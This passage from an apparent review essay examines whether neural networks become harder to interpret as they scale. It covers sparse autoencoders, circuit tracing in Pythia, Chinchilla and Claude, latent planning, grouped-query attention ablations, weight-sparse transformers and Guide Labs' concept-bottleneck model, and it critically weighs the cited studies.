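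The ratings of single neurons don't support a large difference either. After Colin's team corrected for guessing, neurons in a vision transformer and a convolutional network came out about equally clear. A proper comparison would also have to match the kind of unit. As Templeton's team notes, single dimensions of a transformer's residual stream have no special meaning, so it is no surprise if they look polysemantic. A convolutional network's filters are more like a transformer's feed-forward neurons, so researchers should compare those.

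None of these studies of vision transformers shows what happens as the model grows. Kim's three models differ in training but hardly in size. Within these models, deeper layers generally needed more entries, or more active ones, to reach the same error, except for the last two layers.

### A harder model, or one that knows more?

A model might need a larger dictionary because its features are harder to separate or because it has more of them. The London boroughs illustrate the second reason. A small model that never learned the boroughs needs no entries for them, so its dictionary can be short and still complete. Claude has learned all the boroughs, and its dictionary lacks entries for some of them, but the features for the others are no less clear.

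Greater knowledge could also explain why the error fell more slowly in Gao's larger models. An SAE learns common features first, because they reduce the average error most. If a model also stores millions of rare facts, each further entry reduces the remaining error only slightly. But the error could also have fallen more slowly because features in larger models are harder to separate, or because a limit of 32 active entries is too strict for them.

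Researchers could test whether a larger model's knowledge is harder to extract by using a fixed list of concepts, such as 200 cities that a small and a large model both demonstrably know. For each model, they would find the smallest sparse autoencoder dictionary that has features for half of the cities. If the large model needs a bigger dictionary, its knowledge is harder to extract. If the two dictionaries are about the same size, the large model needs more entries overall only because it knows more. The rule that Templeton's team found predicts equal dictionaries because it depends only on a concept's frequency and the number of live entries, but it comes from a single model.

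Gemma Scope 2 already has most of what this test requires. The researchers would have to decide in advance how to treat split features, since a large model might have 11 features for San Francisco where a small model has one. They would also need cities that even the 270-million-parameter model has learned, which would limit the test to fairly well-known ones.

Even if the larger model's features are just as easy to extract, checking it for dangerous knowledge would take more work, because such knowledge may well be rare and a larger model has more rare knowledge to search through.

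## Tracing circuits in small and large language models

Researchers trace circuits to learn how a model gets from one feature to the next, because a dictionary of features only lists what the model represents. They began with small language models, and they now understand two circuits in those models especially well.

### Induction heads and the name-picking circuit

Both circuits consist mainly of attention heads. At each token, a head computes a query q, which works like a search request, and compares it with a key k for each token so far. The better a token's key matches the query, the more weight w the head gives that token. The head's output is a weighted sum of the tokens' values v:

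wⱼ ∝ exp(q·kⱼ/√d)

output = Σⱼ wⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of the query. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, and values determine what it copies.

Induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022, continue repeated patterns. Suppose a text mentions "Dr Okafor" and later reaches "Dr" again. At "Okafor", a head in an early layer has recorded that the previous token was "Dr". At the second "Dr", the induction head's query matches tokens that came after a "Dr", so the head attends to "Okafor" and raises the probability that it comes next. This works even if the name never occurred in training.

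The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Induction heads and duplicate-token heads first detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use this to reduce the name-mover heads' attention to "John". The name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

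Researchers check such a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with those from a prompt in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still answers "Mary", the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. Circuits that pass this test often contain less than 5% of a model's connections.

### The same circuits at several sizes

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) looked for these circuits in Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data. The four tasks included the name task and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the team used a program to search for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. They repeated this search at many points in training.

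The circuits formed at about the same point in training in models of different sizes. Name-mover heads, for example, appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads later changed function. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and stopped at 30 billion, and other heads took over. The three steps of the algorithm stayed the same throughout training, and the larger models used much the same steps. The circuits differed slightly, and the 160-million model's circuit, for example, had no duplicate-token heads.

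Larger models tended to use more components for the same task. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for one task, 0.72 for two others and 0.9 for the fourth. Pythia has only six models in this size range, so only the correlation of 0.9 would pass the usual test of statistical significance. Larger models also have more attention heads in total. Pythia's 160-million-parameter model has 144 heads and its 1.4-billion-parameter model has 384, so a circuit can gain heads and still take up a smaller share of the model.

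These results suggest that a researcher who finds an algorithm in a small model can expect to find it in a larger one, though with more parts to label. But Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that even small models can do, and larger models performed hardly any better on them. The team thinks it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a greater variety of algorithms, would show different trends.

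### Choosing a letter in Chinchilla

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied a task that the smaller models in a family couldn't do. Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, chose the right letter on 68% of four-option multiple-choice questions. Versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters scored 25% and 26%, about the same as guessing. The 7-billion version reached 32% when scored on the text of the answer rather than its letter, so part of its difficulty was with the letters. The team traced only how Chinchilla selects the letter for the correct answer, not how it works out which answer is correct.

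The standard techniques carried over. A transformer's final scores are a sum of what all its components add, so the team could calculate how much each component directly contributes to each letter:

contribution = W f / r

Here f is the component's output, W is the matrix that turns activations into a score for each token, and r is a scaling factor. The team then subtracted the average over A, B, C and D, because a component that raises all four scores equally doesn't help to choose between them.

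Chinchilla has 5,200 components, counting each attention head and each feed-forward layer as one. Of these, 45 (32 heads and 13 feed-forward layers) supplied 80% of the positive contributions to the correct letter. When the team copied these 45 components' activations from one question into another, the model mostly answered with the first question's letter.

Attention patterns helped explain what the heads do. "Correct letter" heads attend from the end of the prompt to the label of the right answer and copy it. They rely on earlier heads to bring information about the right answer's text to the end of the prompt. Some other heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whether or not it is right, so most of these heads can't solve the task alone.

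The team had a less complete explanation of what information the correct letter heads use. On ordinary questions, it could reduce the heads' queries and keys to three dimensions without any loss of performance. Three dimensions are always enough to tell four labels apart, so this is less surprising than it sounds. The more interesting question is whether those dimensions represent something general, such as "second item in the list", or just the letter B.

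To find out, the team changed the labels. With random capitals such as O, E, B and P, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance. With the digits 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. So the heads partly track an item's position in a list and partly depend on the particular letters A to D. The team also found that the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller total effects, and had no satisfying explanation for this.

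Nanda, a co-author, wrote in an informal summary that "nothing fundamentally broke at scale", although the work took many months of tedious manual effort. He guessed that such circuits are messy at every size and felt mildly more optimistic about studying small models, where experiments are much faster. The study can't confirm this guess, because the smaller Chinchilla models couldn't do the task and so had no comparable circuit to examine.

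### Attribution graphs

Much of the work on Chinchilla went into finding out what each component does. Anthropic's attribution graphs instead start from features that people can often name. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build these graphs.

They first train a cross-layer transcoder to imitate the model's feed-forward layers. Each of its features responds to the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones. For a given prompt, the team adds "error nodes", which make up the difference between the imitation and the real model. It also fixes the attention weights at the values they had on that prompt. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

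effect = activation of the first feature × weight between the two

For example, if a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5 (both numbers are invented), it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to that feature's input. Adding up all such contributions gives the total input to "say Austin", so the graph shows where the input came from.

A full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. A program removes the least influential parts. The smaller graph typically has a tenth as many nodes and explains 20% less of the behaviour, but it still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. People then group similar features, label the groups and test the resulting explanation by changing the features in the real model.

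The success rate of about one prompt in four on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from these graphs. For a small 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues report that replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder, without error nodes, gave the same next token as the original model 50% of the time. They tested only prompts that the original model had got right with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases. These figures don't show how success depends on model size, because the first is a judgment about explanations and the second measures how well the modified model reproduces the original's outputs.

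Because the attention weights are fixed, these graphs show what information a head moves but not why it attends to one token rather than another. They would miss part of the name-picking circuit, whose main function is to get the last heads to attend to "Mary". A July 2025 update in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's team publishes its research, added a way to break down attention as well.

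Several groups have since built attribution graphs for small open models. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors, who come from five organisations, say that these models' behaviours and mechanisms are often less "exciting" than Haiku's. In many cases, error nodes also take up so much of the graph that researchers cannot trace the important circuits. Each graph covers a single prompt, so it can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not directly how it adds numbers in general.

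Anthropic has also applied the method to larger models. In February 2026, it reported experimenting with attribution graphs as a practical tool when it assessed the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku. The number of features to interpret is a serious obstacle. According to a June 2026 post in the Transformer Circuits Thread, even short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many of the features concern syntax or other things that don't matter for safety.

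Automation may help people read attribution graphs. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) describes using a language model to group and label the features in a graph, which had been slow manual work. The test covered 15 graphs from a single model, and the method ignores where in the model or the prompt each feature is active. If such tools become reliable, the size of a graph will matter less than whether its features are meaningful.

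### Circuits that appear only in larger models

Haiku's more exciting mechanisms include planning. When asked to complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku ended the second line with "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written the second line. Changing these features affected the last word only when the change was made at the line break. The team found features for planned words in about half of the poems it investigated.

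Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for planning in Qwen-3, a family of open models from Alibaba. By their definition, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to produce that word and shapes the words before it. Their simplest test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an" only because "accountant" comes next.

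Models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a". Performance improved gradually in the middle sizes, and the 14-billion model got over 80% of the "an" answers right. Its circuits contained features for the planned word, which activated features for saying "an". When the researchers switched off the planning features, the model got fewer "an" answers right. The 4-billion and 8-billion models had similar features, and multiplying their activations by five corrected many of the models' mistakes. But even the larger models rarely planned far ahead in rhyming couplets.

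Evidence about couplets in other open models is mixed. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers for detecting information in a model's activations. The probes did better at the line break than at the first word after it, and their advantage grew from 0.11 in the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to 0.38 in the 27-billion-parameter one. But *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) changed features at the line break in several small open models and found that the rhyme never changed in the 8,640 lines they then wrote. The same interventions did redirect the rhyme when applied as the model produced the rhyming word.

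These results are compatible, since a model can contain information that it doesn't use. *Planning or Improvisation?* lists model size as one possible reason for the difference from Haiku, which it takes to be 100 to 1,000 times as large as the models it tested. Small models may therefore have no rhyme planning to study. The stable circuits in Pythia are for tasks that small models already do well, and they provide little evidence about mechanisms that appear later.

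### Pythia and Qwen2.5 compared

Many researchers expect circuits to get harder to trace as models grow. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons to expect this at 70 billion parameters and above: components can combine in many more ways, superposition may be more severe, and each output may depend on more heads. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that the design of the attention layers matters more than model size.

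In standard multi-head attention, which Pythia uses, every head has its own queries, keys and values. Qwen2.5, an earlier model family from Alibaba, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. In its 7-billion-parameter model, each layer has 28 heads and four sets of keys and values, so seven heads share each set.

Venkatesh removed heads one after another, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of the model's performance on a task. A low count means the circuit is concentrated in few heads. The tasks were name-picking, induction on random tokens, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For the recall task, Venkatesh tested each model first on facts it knew and then on facts that all three models in its family knew.

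| Model | Name-picking | Induction | Facts the model knows | Facts the whole family knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 | 135 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 36 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 4 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |

The families differ greatly on induction and facts, and much less on name-picking. Size has no consistent effect. Induction takes slightly more removals in the larger models of both families, but name-picking in Pythia goes from 5 to 2 to 3. For Pythia-6.9B, the count for facts is either 4 or 93, depending on which facts Venkatesh used. Size alone clearly doesn't determine these counts, but it is much less certain whether attention design does.

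The families also differ in training data, training recipe and how they divide text into tokens. Venkatesh acknowledges this and says that only matched models, trained with and without grouped-query attention, could isolate the effect. The prompts differed too, as Pythia had to complete sentences about the facts and Qwen2.5 had to answer questions about them. With only one family per design, any of these differences could be responsible.

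A removal also disables more heads in Qwen2.5, where six or seven share one set of keys and values, than in Pythia, where it disables only one. This shows in the paper's list of the five most important name-picking heads, which in every Qwen2.5 model are neighbours that share a single set.

Pythia's induction circuits become more concentrated than Qwen2.5's when shared sets are counted as the units. The six removals in Qwen2.5-7B are 5.4% of its 112 sets, while the 28 in Pythia-6.9B are 2.7% of its 1,024 heads. At the middle size, the removals are 6 of 56 sets (10.7%) for Qwen2.5 and 22 of 384 heads (5.7%) for Pythia. Pythia's name-picking circuit is also more concentrated at the largest size, with 3 removals out of 1,024 heads compared with 1 out of 112 sets for Qwen2.5.

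The correction changes the results on facts less. For facts that every model in a family can recall, Qwen2.5-7B still needs a far smaller share (1 of 112) than Pythia-6.9B (93 of 1,024). When the facts are chosen separately for each model from those it can recall, Qwen2.5 needs the smaller share at the two smaller sizes, but Pythia needs the smaller share at the largest size, with 4 of 1,024.

A low count on facts may also mean less than it seems. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the critical heads for facts are in the first attention layer, and every later layer depends on its output. Removing one of these heads could therefore destroy fact recall by disrupting the model's processing of text in general, even if the head has no specific role in recalling facts.

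Venkatesh's own results make this quite likely. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same first-layer head matters most for both picking names and recalling facts. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the top heads for the two tasks share one set of keys and values. Picking a name from the sentence and recalling a capital city have little in common, so a component that is essential to both probably does something more basic. Venkatesh also removed randomly chosen heads from the middle layers and found no damage, but that only shows that the first-layer head matters more than they do. Measuring how much removing that head harms ordinary text prediction would be more informative.

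This could also explain why Qwen2.5's most important heads for facts stay the same for easy and hard facts, while Pythia's change. Venkatesh sees this stability as an advantage for safety monitoring. But a head that the model needs for nearly everything would rank as important for any fact, so monitoring it would reveal little about which fact the model was recalling.

Another weakness of the name-picking results is that the Pythia models barely preferred the right name. Their average score differences of 0.29 to 0.55 correspond to about a 57% to 63% chance of choosing the right name over the wrong one. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a clearer preference, at about 80%. Most of a slight preference is easy to remove, so a count of two or three heads isn't strong evidence of a compact circuit. It is also odd that Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in Pythia-160M, since Tigges and colleagues found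 induction heads at work in that model's name-picking circuit.

The paper is also inconsistent about the smallest Qwen2.5 model. Its table gives one removal for fact recall, but the text at one point gives eight. Venkatesh's claim that fact recall collapses abruptly into a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters depends on the figure of eight. If one is correct, the 0.5-billion-parameter model already has a bottleneck, and only its location changes with size, from the fifth attention layer to the first.

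Another of the paper's results favours 8% over 80%. Removing every head in both of those layers cut the 0.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from about 54% to 12.7%, a relative drop of 77%, so it would be strange if removing a single head from one of the layers caused an 80% drop. Even so, something other than size could explain an abrupt change between two neighbouring sizes in one model family.

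Venkatesh concludes that large deployed models may be easier to analyse than people assume, because most of them share keys and values in this way. The experiments don't establish this, but they do give a good reason to report a model's attention design alongside its size, and to count removals in units that are comparable across models.

### Finding a circuit and understanding it

If Venkatesh's counts were right and one head did carry out fact recall, researchers would know where to look but not how the head finds "Paris" from "the capital of France". The name-picking circuit in GPT-2 small is spread across 26 heads, but researchers understand it much better because they have worked out and tested what each group of heads does. In Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues located 45 important components out of thousands, but the meaning they proposed for the "correct letter" heads only partly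 held up when the labels changed.

Changing the prompt is a good way to tell the two achievements apart. Researchers who understand a circuit should be able to predict what it will do with labels, names or facts that they didn't use to find it, and counting the circuit's attention heads doesn't test whether they can.

A model may also have more than one circuit for a task. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short logical proofs. They extracted circuits from an ordinary model and from one in which training had forced 75% of the weights to zero, and checked how similar they were.

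Sheng and Fu used the same models and task throughout, but the overlap they found between circuits depended on the method of comparison. When they compared the ten highest-scoring heads from each model and broke ties by a fixed rule, the circuits overlapped a lot. When they broke ties at random, the overlap fell sharply. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, there was little overlap, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance.

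Comparisons across model sizes also depend on how circuits are defined and compared. Tigges and colleagues found the same algorithm in small and large models by checking what groups of heads do, but the circuits might have looked quite different if they had compared individual connections. The finding that larger models have larger circuits depends on requiring a circuit to preserve 80% of the model's performance. A stricter threshold would add components, and might add more in some models than in others.

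## Models trained to be interpretable at increasing size

Ordinary training rewards a model only for its outputs, so nothing discourages the model from tangling its computations together. If larger models are harder to interpret, the cause could be their size or how developers train them. Two recent projects help to separate these explanations because researchers trained language models to be interpretable and varied their size. If such models become clearer as they grow, size alone can't explain why ordinary models are hard to understand. After finding no benefit from scale alone, Zimmermann and colleagues called for image models designed to be interpretable too.

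### Transformers with most of their weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each feed-forward neuron is connected to every number in the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers whose neurons have only a few connections each (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

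Such a model has two sizes, its total number of weights and its number of nonzero weights, and the team could change one without the other. Suppose a matrix connects 1,000 numbers in the residual stream to 4,000 neurons and has 40,000 nonzero weights, or ten per neuron. In a model twice as wide, the matrix connects 2,000 numbers to 8,000 neurons, so it has four times as many weights in total. If it still has 40,000 nonzero weights, that leaves only five per neuron.

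The team trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks to test them. One task is to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it. The program deleted components by freezing them at their average activation while keeping the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The team measured interpretability by the number of connections left in the circuit, averaged over the tasks.

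The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues worked out three circuits by hand in roughly a day each, but chose these three because they looked simple.

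The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model determines how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers expected a very long list to dilute this average, so that the model would close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a low number of connections.

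### More room and more connections

The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Among sparse models with the same total size, those with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but were less capable. The team studied how this trade-off between interpretability and capability changed with model size.

When OpenAI researchers made their models wider but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, the models became more capable and their circuits became smaller. *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI's summary for general readers, takes this as a sign that larger models could be both capable and interpretable, but does not guarantee that the approach will extend to more capable systems.

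Ordinary models don't grow in this way, because nearly all the weights developers add are nonzero. Gao's team found that allowing more nonzero weights at the same total size made the circuits larger, whereas increasing the total size alone made them simpler, as the theory of superposition would suggest. Training on more text also tended to enlarge the circuits, even though it improved the models' predictions. If overfitting makes models messy, more text should have made the circuits smaller, though these models may have had little overfitting to begin with.

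The result for extra connections was different on another test, which checked whether circuits still worked when each component could take only two values, like a switch. A component that passes is easier to describe, because nobody has to explain why it was strongly rather than weakly active. The results were noisy, but circuits generally passed more easily in models with more total weights and in models with more nonzero weights.

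Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, partly because current chips process solid blocks of numbers much faster than scattered ones. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and hope instead to build a series up to the level of GPT-3. A review from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still describes scaling past tens of millions of nonzero weights as a challenge.

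### Do the small circuits describe the model?

A program that looks for the smallest working circuit may find one that the model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with simple stories instead of code. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two of the three tasks. On the third, only some of them did, and the difference was smaller.

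Drori then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The program found a circuit of about 30 components that did this with over 95% accuracy, even though there was no reason for the model to contain such a circuit. The corresponding real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten components.

In another test, the program searched for circuits using only sentences that mention a man and a woman. The original model got 81% of sentences with two men or two women right, but many of the circuits got almost all of them wrong, so those circuits can't have been what the model was using.

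Drori blames the search method rather than sparse training. Drori's version also set deleted components to zero, while Gao's team replaced them with averages and so may have found more faithful circuits. Gao's team had checked that removing a circuit from the full model badly damages the model's performance on the task. This shows that the circuit's components matter, but not that they work the same way when the rest of the model is present. The 16-fold difference needs confirmation with a stricter search.

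In a later study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by testing individual weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one feed-forward weight to zero at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking".

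To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it didn't. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss by 9 units, and restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss by 1, the rule scores 0.9. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule reliably scored at least 0.75 on new text and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

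About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in one of OpenAI's sparse models and 10% in a sparse model by Drori. Only 1.5% passed in an ordinary model with the same architecture as Drori's, and 0.4% in the Pythia model with 70 million parameters. Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights clearer, but most of the nonzero ones still have no short explanation. The study didn't test whether the share of weights that pass changes with model size.

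### A module made of concepts

The company Guide Labs tried a different approach, in which the model must express its final internal state in terms of concepts. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, put a module between a transformer's last layer and its output. The module splits the internal state h at each token into three parts:

h = k + u + ε

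The first part, k, is a weighted sum of known concepts, such as Mediterranean cuisine or formal tone. The second, u, is a weighted sum of initially unlabeled concepts that the model discovers in training. The third, ε, is the remainder.

The model computes each token's score by multiplying the internal state by a fixed list of weights, so the score splits into the same three parts. In an invented example, "Paris" gets a score of 10, with 6 from known concepts, 3 from discovered ones and 1 from the remainder. The parts always add up exactly because ε, the remainder, is defined as whatever k and u leave out. They would add up even if the concepts were meaningless, so the interesting questions are how large the remainder is and whether the labels are right.

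The known concepts come from a library of over 33,000 concepts. The company used a language model to tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into concepts, and trained a smaller model to label the rest of the training text. In a blind test covering 34 concepts, eight people rated how well labels fitted the words associated with each concept. The automatic labels averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for labels written by other people.

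### The four measures and the fitted law

Madsen and colleagues trained two families of models with the module. One family predicts the next token, and the other, made up of diffusion language models, fills in blanked-out tokens. They varied training compute across three orders of magnitude. At each of four compute budgets, they trained models of several sizes and gave the larger ones less text. This lets readers separate the effect of size from that of data, which few other comparisons do.

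The team used four measures:

- Concept loss is the error in detecting which known concepts are present in new text.
- Independence loss measures how much the known and discovered parts overlap.
- Concept contribution is the share of the output scores that comes from known and discovered concepts rather than the remainder.
- Known concept alignment is a language model's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the tokens that a concept promotes match its label.

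All four improved with compute in both families. The team then fitted each measure m to the number of parameters P and training tokens D:

m(P,D) = e ± (A_P·P^−α + A_D·D^−β)

The constant e is the value the measure approaches as the model and its training data grow without limit. The sign is plus for the two losses, which fall towards e, and minus for the other two measures, which rise towards it. The exponents α and β determine how quickly each term shrinks. For alignment in the diffusion models, α is 0.022 and β is 0.346, so doubling the parameters shrinks the first term by 1.5%, while doubling the data shrinks the second by 21%.

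Concept loss and independence loss improved mainly with more parameters, alignment improved mainly with more data, and concept contribution depended on both. A developer with a fixed compute budget therefore can't get the best result on all four. Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that a larger model has more capacity to represent the concepts, while more data clarifies what each one means.

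### Forecasting the 8-billion-parameter model

The company also trained Steerling-8B, a much larger diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens. It used the small models to forecast Steerling-8B's results in two ways, once with the law for parameters and data and once with a simpler law that uses only total compute.

| Measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from parameters and data | Steerling-8B |
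|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

The forecasts for contribution and alignment were fairly close. The exact match on concept loss is less impressive, because this measure averages over more than 33,000 concepts, and nearly all of them are absent from any given passage. Assuming a passage contains about ten of them, a module that ignored the text and gave every concept its average probability would already have a loss of about 0.003.

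Guide Labs reports that the independence loss was better than predicted, which is true of the forecast from compute alone. But the loss was two and a half times as high as the forecast from the law for parameters and data. That law explains 94% of the variation in this measure among the small diffusion models, compared with 75% for compute alone.

The large model also had problems in training that the small ones had not shown, so it didn't simply continue their trend. Its independence loss rose sharply in the last third of the main training run, to a peak of about 2.7. The team blamed its training schedule and changed several things, including the formula that penalises overlap, before the loss came down to 1.55. After further training to follow instructions, the loss rose to 2.86, worse than either forecast.

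### Objections to the measures

One objection is that a model will naturally do well on measures it was trained to improve. Guide Labs acknowledges that the four measures test "the specific interface that the architecture was trained to provide". Training directly rewards detecting the known concepts, keeping the two kinds of concept separate and leaving a small remainder. Improvement on these three measures shows that larger models learn the interface better, but it isn't evidence that the rest of the model has become clearer.

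The company can reply that alignment improved in the small models even though their training didn't directly reward it. Steerling-8B did later receive some training to connect concepts with suitable words, but its score rose only from 3.73 to 3.77. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the concepts mean what their labels suggest, although a language model assigned the scores and 3.77 is well short of 5.

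The remainder, which accounts for about 12% of Steerling-8B's output scores by Madsen and colleagues' measure, could also hide important computation. They tried removing it, but the model lost so much capability that they kept it. The other 88% includes discovered concepts, so that figure overstates how much of the output a person can explain using the original labels.

A bigger gap is that the module describes only the final internal state. The module makes up about 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters, and the rest is largely an ordinary transformer. For the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the module might show that a concept for state capitals raised the score of "Austin", but it would not show whether the model first identified Texas. The team says its approach doesn't make the whole model transparent. The approach is meant to answer particular questions, such as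 which concepts influenced an output, and a partial view may be enough for those.

Guide Labs has a commercial interest, since it offers Steerling-8B through its own product. Its technical report does include unflattering results, such as the rise in independence loss and an early version of the model that responded poorly to steering with concepts. The company has also released the model, so outsiders can test it. A good independent test would rate neurons or trace circuits in the transformer itself, at several sizes, with and without the module.

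### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues conclude, on limited evidence, that the module imposes a small penalty that stays constant with scale. Taken literally, their fits imply that models with the module improve faster with compute than those without it and would eventually overtake them. The team thinks the slope is misleading because the concept library is the same size in every model. It makes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter transformer, so the smallest models have a large disadvantage that shrinks as model size increases.

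Nobody has trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the same data without the module, so nobody has directly measured how much the module reduces performance at that size. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. After training to follow instructions, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, while three of the five models in that comparison scored above 50%. The extra compute could explain much of the gap, but the comparison can't show how much.

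### What follows for ordinary models

Both projects are evidence against the idea that size alone makes a model harder to interpret. But OpenAI's experiment fixed the number of nonzero weights and Guide Labs' fixed the number of concepts, both of which normally grow with model size. A wider model with the same 33,000 concepts has more room for each, so it is no surprise that it separates them better. An ordinary model can use the extra room to learn more features, which may then be as crowded as before.

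Applying either method to a finished model also requires training something new. In a comment on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao called the need for special pretraining a downside of the sparse approach, but one the team accepted because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

To connect sparse models to ordinary ones, Gao's team trained a sparse model alongside a small ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, which became much more likely to use a single mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. The team suggests building bridged sparse models for narrow but important behaviour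 in large models, such as deception, which would take fewer resources than explaining everything.

Researchers may be able to trace fairly compact circuits even in models that weren't trained to be interpretable, provided that they work with neurons rather than individual weights. Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons in ordinary language models describe circuits as sparsely as SAE features do. This is compatible with Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's finding that hardly any single weights in ordinary models have a short explanation, because a neuron can have a clear role even if each of its thousands of connections contributes very little.

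## How large image and language models must be to be useful

The evidence so far comes mostly from comparing models of different sizes. But researchers also want a model that does something worth explaining, and an image model may do that at a much smaller size than a language model.

Joseph (2024), in *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, presented an early version of the Prisma toolkit and invited more researchers to study models that handle images. Nanda collaborated on the post. A few days later, one commenter set out a fuller argument for doing so:

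- Image models do impressive things at much smaller sizes than language models. There is less to interpret, and the step from toy models to impressive ones is shorter.
- For some image models, people know exactly what the correct output is.
- Images force researchers to deal with concepts that have no names.
- What researchers learn from images would carry over to text.

The commenter mostly had in mind models that generate pictures and image autoencoders, which compress a picture into a shorter list of numbers and then rebuild it. These are different from sparse autoencoders, which researchers train to study another model. For someone who only cares about language models, the convenience of image models matters only if the claim that findings carry over to language models is true. The other three claims are independent of each other, so the argument could still hold if one of them were false.

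### Stable Diffusion and GPT-3

The commenter's main example was Stable Diffusion, an image generator from 2022. A text encoder turns the user's description into numbers. The main network then starts from random noise and removes a little of it at a time, guided by the description. It does this on a compressed version of the picture, which the decoder half of an autoencoder then expands into pixels.

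The commenter based the claim about size on an April 2023 blog post, *The surprising parameter efficiency of vision models*. The post lists 890 million parameters for the original Stable Diffusion and 175 billion for GPT-3, about 200 times as many. Stable Diffusion is even smaller than GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and was a poor assistant.

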